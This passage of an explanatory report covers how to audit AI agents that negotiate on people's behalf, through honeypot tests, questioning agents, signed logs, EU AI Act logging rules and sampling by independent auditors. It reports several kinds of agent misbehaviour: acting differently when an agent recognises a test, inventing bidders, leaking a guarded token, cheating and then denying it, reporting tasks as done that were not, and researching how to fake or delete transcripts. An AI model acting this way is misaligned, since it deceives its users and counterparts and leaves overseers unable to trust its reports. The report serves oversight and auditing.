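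An agent may also behave better when it recognises a test. Reid and colleagues recommend "honeypot" evaluations for detecting collusion. In different runs, the agent's instructions might state that it is being evaluated, that it is in real use or that no monitoring is active, while everything else stays the same. Suppose a seller's agent invented bidders in 20% of runs labelled as real sales and 2% of runs labelled as tests. An ordinary replay that the agent recognised as a test would then understate how often it invents bidders in real sales. Equal rates are less informative, since the agent may have ignored the label and recognised the test from other clues, such as hundreds of identical desks.

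### Asking the agents what they did

Questioning the agents takes far fewer resources than a replay. Trials by the company AE Studio in autumn 2026 suggest that questioning can work. According to TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys*, AE Studio had coding agents repair a faulty pricing service while guarding a secret token. A forum with 24 other agents had the solution, but joining required providing the token and running an installation script. Across 181 trials, agents leaked the token in 15% and ran the script in 24%, compared with 2% and 0% on ordinary forums.

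The agents rarely volunteered what they had done:

| Action | Agents that did it | Told their users unprompted | Admitted it when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up the token | 43 | 8 (19%) | 43 (100%) |
| Ran the script | 117 | 15 (13%) | 109 (93%) |

These counts must include additional runs, because 15% of 181 is only about 27. They also provide much more evidence about some models than others. Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* lists nine models and reports that most of the leaked secrets came from DeepSeek and GLM-5.3. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, so there were no leaks for it to admit. The perfect admission rate therefore mostly shows how a few models respond after giving in.

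Other evidence shows that agents sometimes misreport what they did. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). When questioned afterwards, models often failed to admit it, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, also documents coding agents misreporting their own work. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents with access to email and Discord, and some agents reported tasks as done when they weren't.

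The contrast may come partly from the questions asked. Whether an agent posted a token has a yes-or-no answer, but whether a seller's agent misled a buyer is a matter of judgement. An agent that presented $90 as a fair price could sincerely deny misleading the buyer. An auditor would do better to ask who made the $88 offer, when, and in which conversation, then check the answer against the log.

Loyalty is another difference. AE Studio's agents had broken their own users' instructions, and their answers told those users about a risk to themselves. A seller's agent that admitted to inventing a bidder would be giving an outsider evidence against its own owner, possibly after being told to keep its tactics private. The AE Studio results are more relevant to the buyer's side. After each deal, the owner of the buyer's agent could ask it, "Did you reveal my maximum price?" Waiting for the agent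 to mention it would be a mistake, because few of AE Studio's agents volunteered such information.

An agent can answer questions about a task while the conversation is still in its context. If an auditor starts a new session months later and gives the agent its old log, the agent can only interpret the text as any other reader would. It does not remember why it wrote a message, so its explanation may be a plausible guess.

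High admission rates also don't measure how often innocent agents confess. If all 1,000 guilty agents in the 100,000 negotiations confessed, and 10% of the innocent ones agreed with a leading question, the auditor would collect 1,000 true confessions and 9,900 false ones, so only about 9% of the confessions would be true. Before relying on the answers, the auditor should ask the same questions about deals where the conduct is known not to have occurred.

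Agents may be more useful as witnesses to what other agents did. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a competition to solve mathematical problems in which a flaw let some agents submit false proofs. About a quarter of the agents objected without being asked. One messaged three others directly, and another confirmed the flaw, declined to use it and filed a bug report. These agents could see other agents' submissions and were losing problems to the ones that cheated. The desk buyer's agent sees only its own conversation, so it would find it much harder to notice that the seller invents a new bidder for every customer.

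### Who keeps the logs

In an August 2026 framework for Australia's industry department, Reid and colleagues explain how organisations that share a marketplace could connect their records. Every agent would have a verifiable identity linked to a responsible organisation. Each organisation would keep its own part of the log and sign it with a cryptographic mark that only it can produce but anyone can check. A shared log would reveal later tampering.

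A signature shows that the seller committed itself to a record, but not that the record was true or complete when the seller signed it. The messages between the agents are easiest to secure because both sides can sign the same copy as they exchange them. Only one side signs the records of its private reasoning and its conversations with other customers, and the audit depends most on that side's honesty when checking whether a bidder existed.

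The agent shouldn't write its own log either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts because they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check them. The software that runs the agent should therefore record its messages and tool calls somewhere the agent can't reach.

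Reid and colleagues note that competing standards could prevent identities from working across companies' systems, and that no institution is clearly responsible for connecting them. Their framework also offers options and doesn't require anyone to keep anything.

The EU's AI Act imposes logging duties on few bargaining agents. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Companies that provide or use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and pricing life and health insurance. An agent that negotiates pay with job applicants might therefore count as high-risk, but one that haggles over a desk or an internet bill normally would not.

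These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Even then, an event log need not contain either party's reservation value, and the Act lets authorities request logs but gives the counterpart no right to see them. Six months could also be too short for the trained buyer, whose 31 deals might stretch over several years.

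### Confidentiality and access

The seller has legitimate reasons not to hand over its full log, which may reveal its minimum price, other customers' messages and tactics that it paid to develop. The seller can't take this information back once another company has it. But if the seller can withhold the whole log, the buyer can never prove that a bidder was invented.

An independent auditor can read records that the other party is not allowed to see. The Hugging Face investigation is a useful precedent. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts with the outside investigators. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, and the report states that nothing important to the conclusions was redacted except where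 noted.

Wijk and colleagues were supposed to visit only once, but they returned once to ask how OpenAI had put the data together and again to get a more comprehensive set of transcripts. An auditor of the desk seller would face the same problem if the seller supplied 500 conversations and none contained a false claim. The auditor would need to know how many conversations there were in total and who chose the 500. It would be safer for the auditor to draw the sample.

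Some questions can be answered without anyone reading the log. Reid and colleagues mention cryptographic methods that let an agent prove it has enough money without showing its balance. A marketplace could similarly certify that another account had bid at least $88 for the desk, without naming the bidder. That would stop a seller's agent from inventing an offer, although the seller could still ask a friend to place one.

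A marketplace could store both sides' reservation values under seal before the negotiation, and an auditor would open them only in a dispute. An owner might still lie about the value. If the buyer's limit is $100 and the price is $90, a seller who entered $80 instead of $40 would appear to have taken 50% of the surplus rather than 83%. The marketplace can discourage this lie by giving the agent the stored value as its limit. The seller's agent would then refuse every offer below $80, including many that its owner would have accepted.

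Given the screening figures, the following compromise seems reasonable. The marketplace would run the first test on prices and messages from all 100,000 deals, with code numbers in place of names. It would run the second test inside the seller's systems, so that the auditor receives only the result. People would then read the full logs from both sides for about 1,058 deals (about 1%). About 248 of these would be acceptable deals, so the auditor should owe those parties confidentiality too.

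### The minimum record

No single log supports every measure, and some measures need a working agent more than they need a log:

| Measure | What an analyst needs |
|---|---|
| Surplus share and Nash price | Both reservation values from before the talks, what each side could do without a deal, and the price |
| Agreement rate and efficiency | The same for every negotiation, including those that failed |
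| Going price | Dates, conditions and prices of comparable sales |
| Average agent's price | Results from other agents with the same instructions and a similar counterpart |
| Extortion factor and its error | Every move in order, the payoffs, and a stable identity for each player |
| Exploitability | A copy of the agent that the analyst can run against adversaries |
| External and swap regret | Every move, the alternatives available at each step, and their payoffs |
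| Policy regret | The same, plus the counterpart or reliable evidence of how it responds to other moves |
| Shaping | All deals between the two agents, changes to their models, instructions or notes, and a comparison with unshaped partners |
| Threats and false claims | Complete messages, the marketplace's rules, and the records behind each factual claim |
| Replay | Exact model versions and settings, instructions, notes and tool results at each step, and access to both agents |

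An analyst can gather some of this later. Prices of similar desks will probably still be available next year, and anyone can build new adversaries to test an agent. The reservation values, the agent's notes and the exact model version are much harder to recover, so the marketplace should store them before the first offer.
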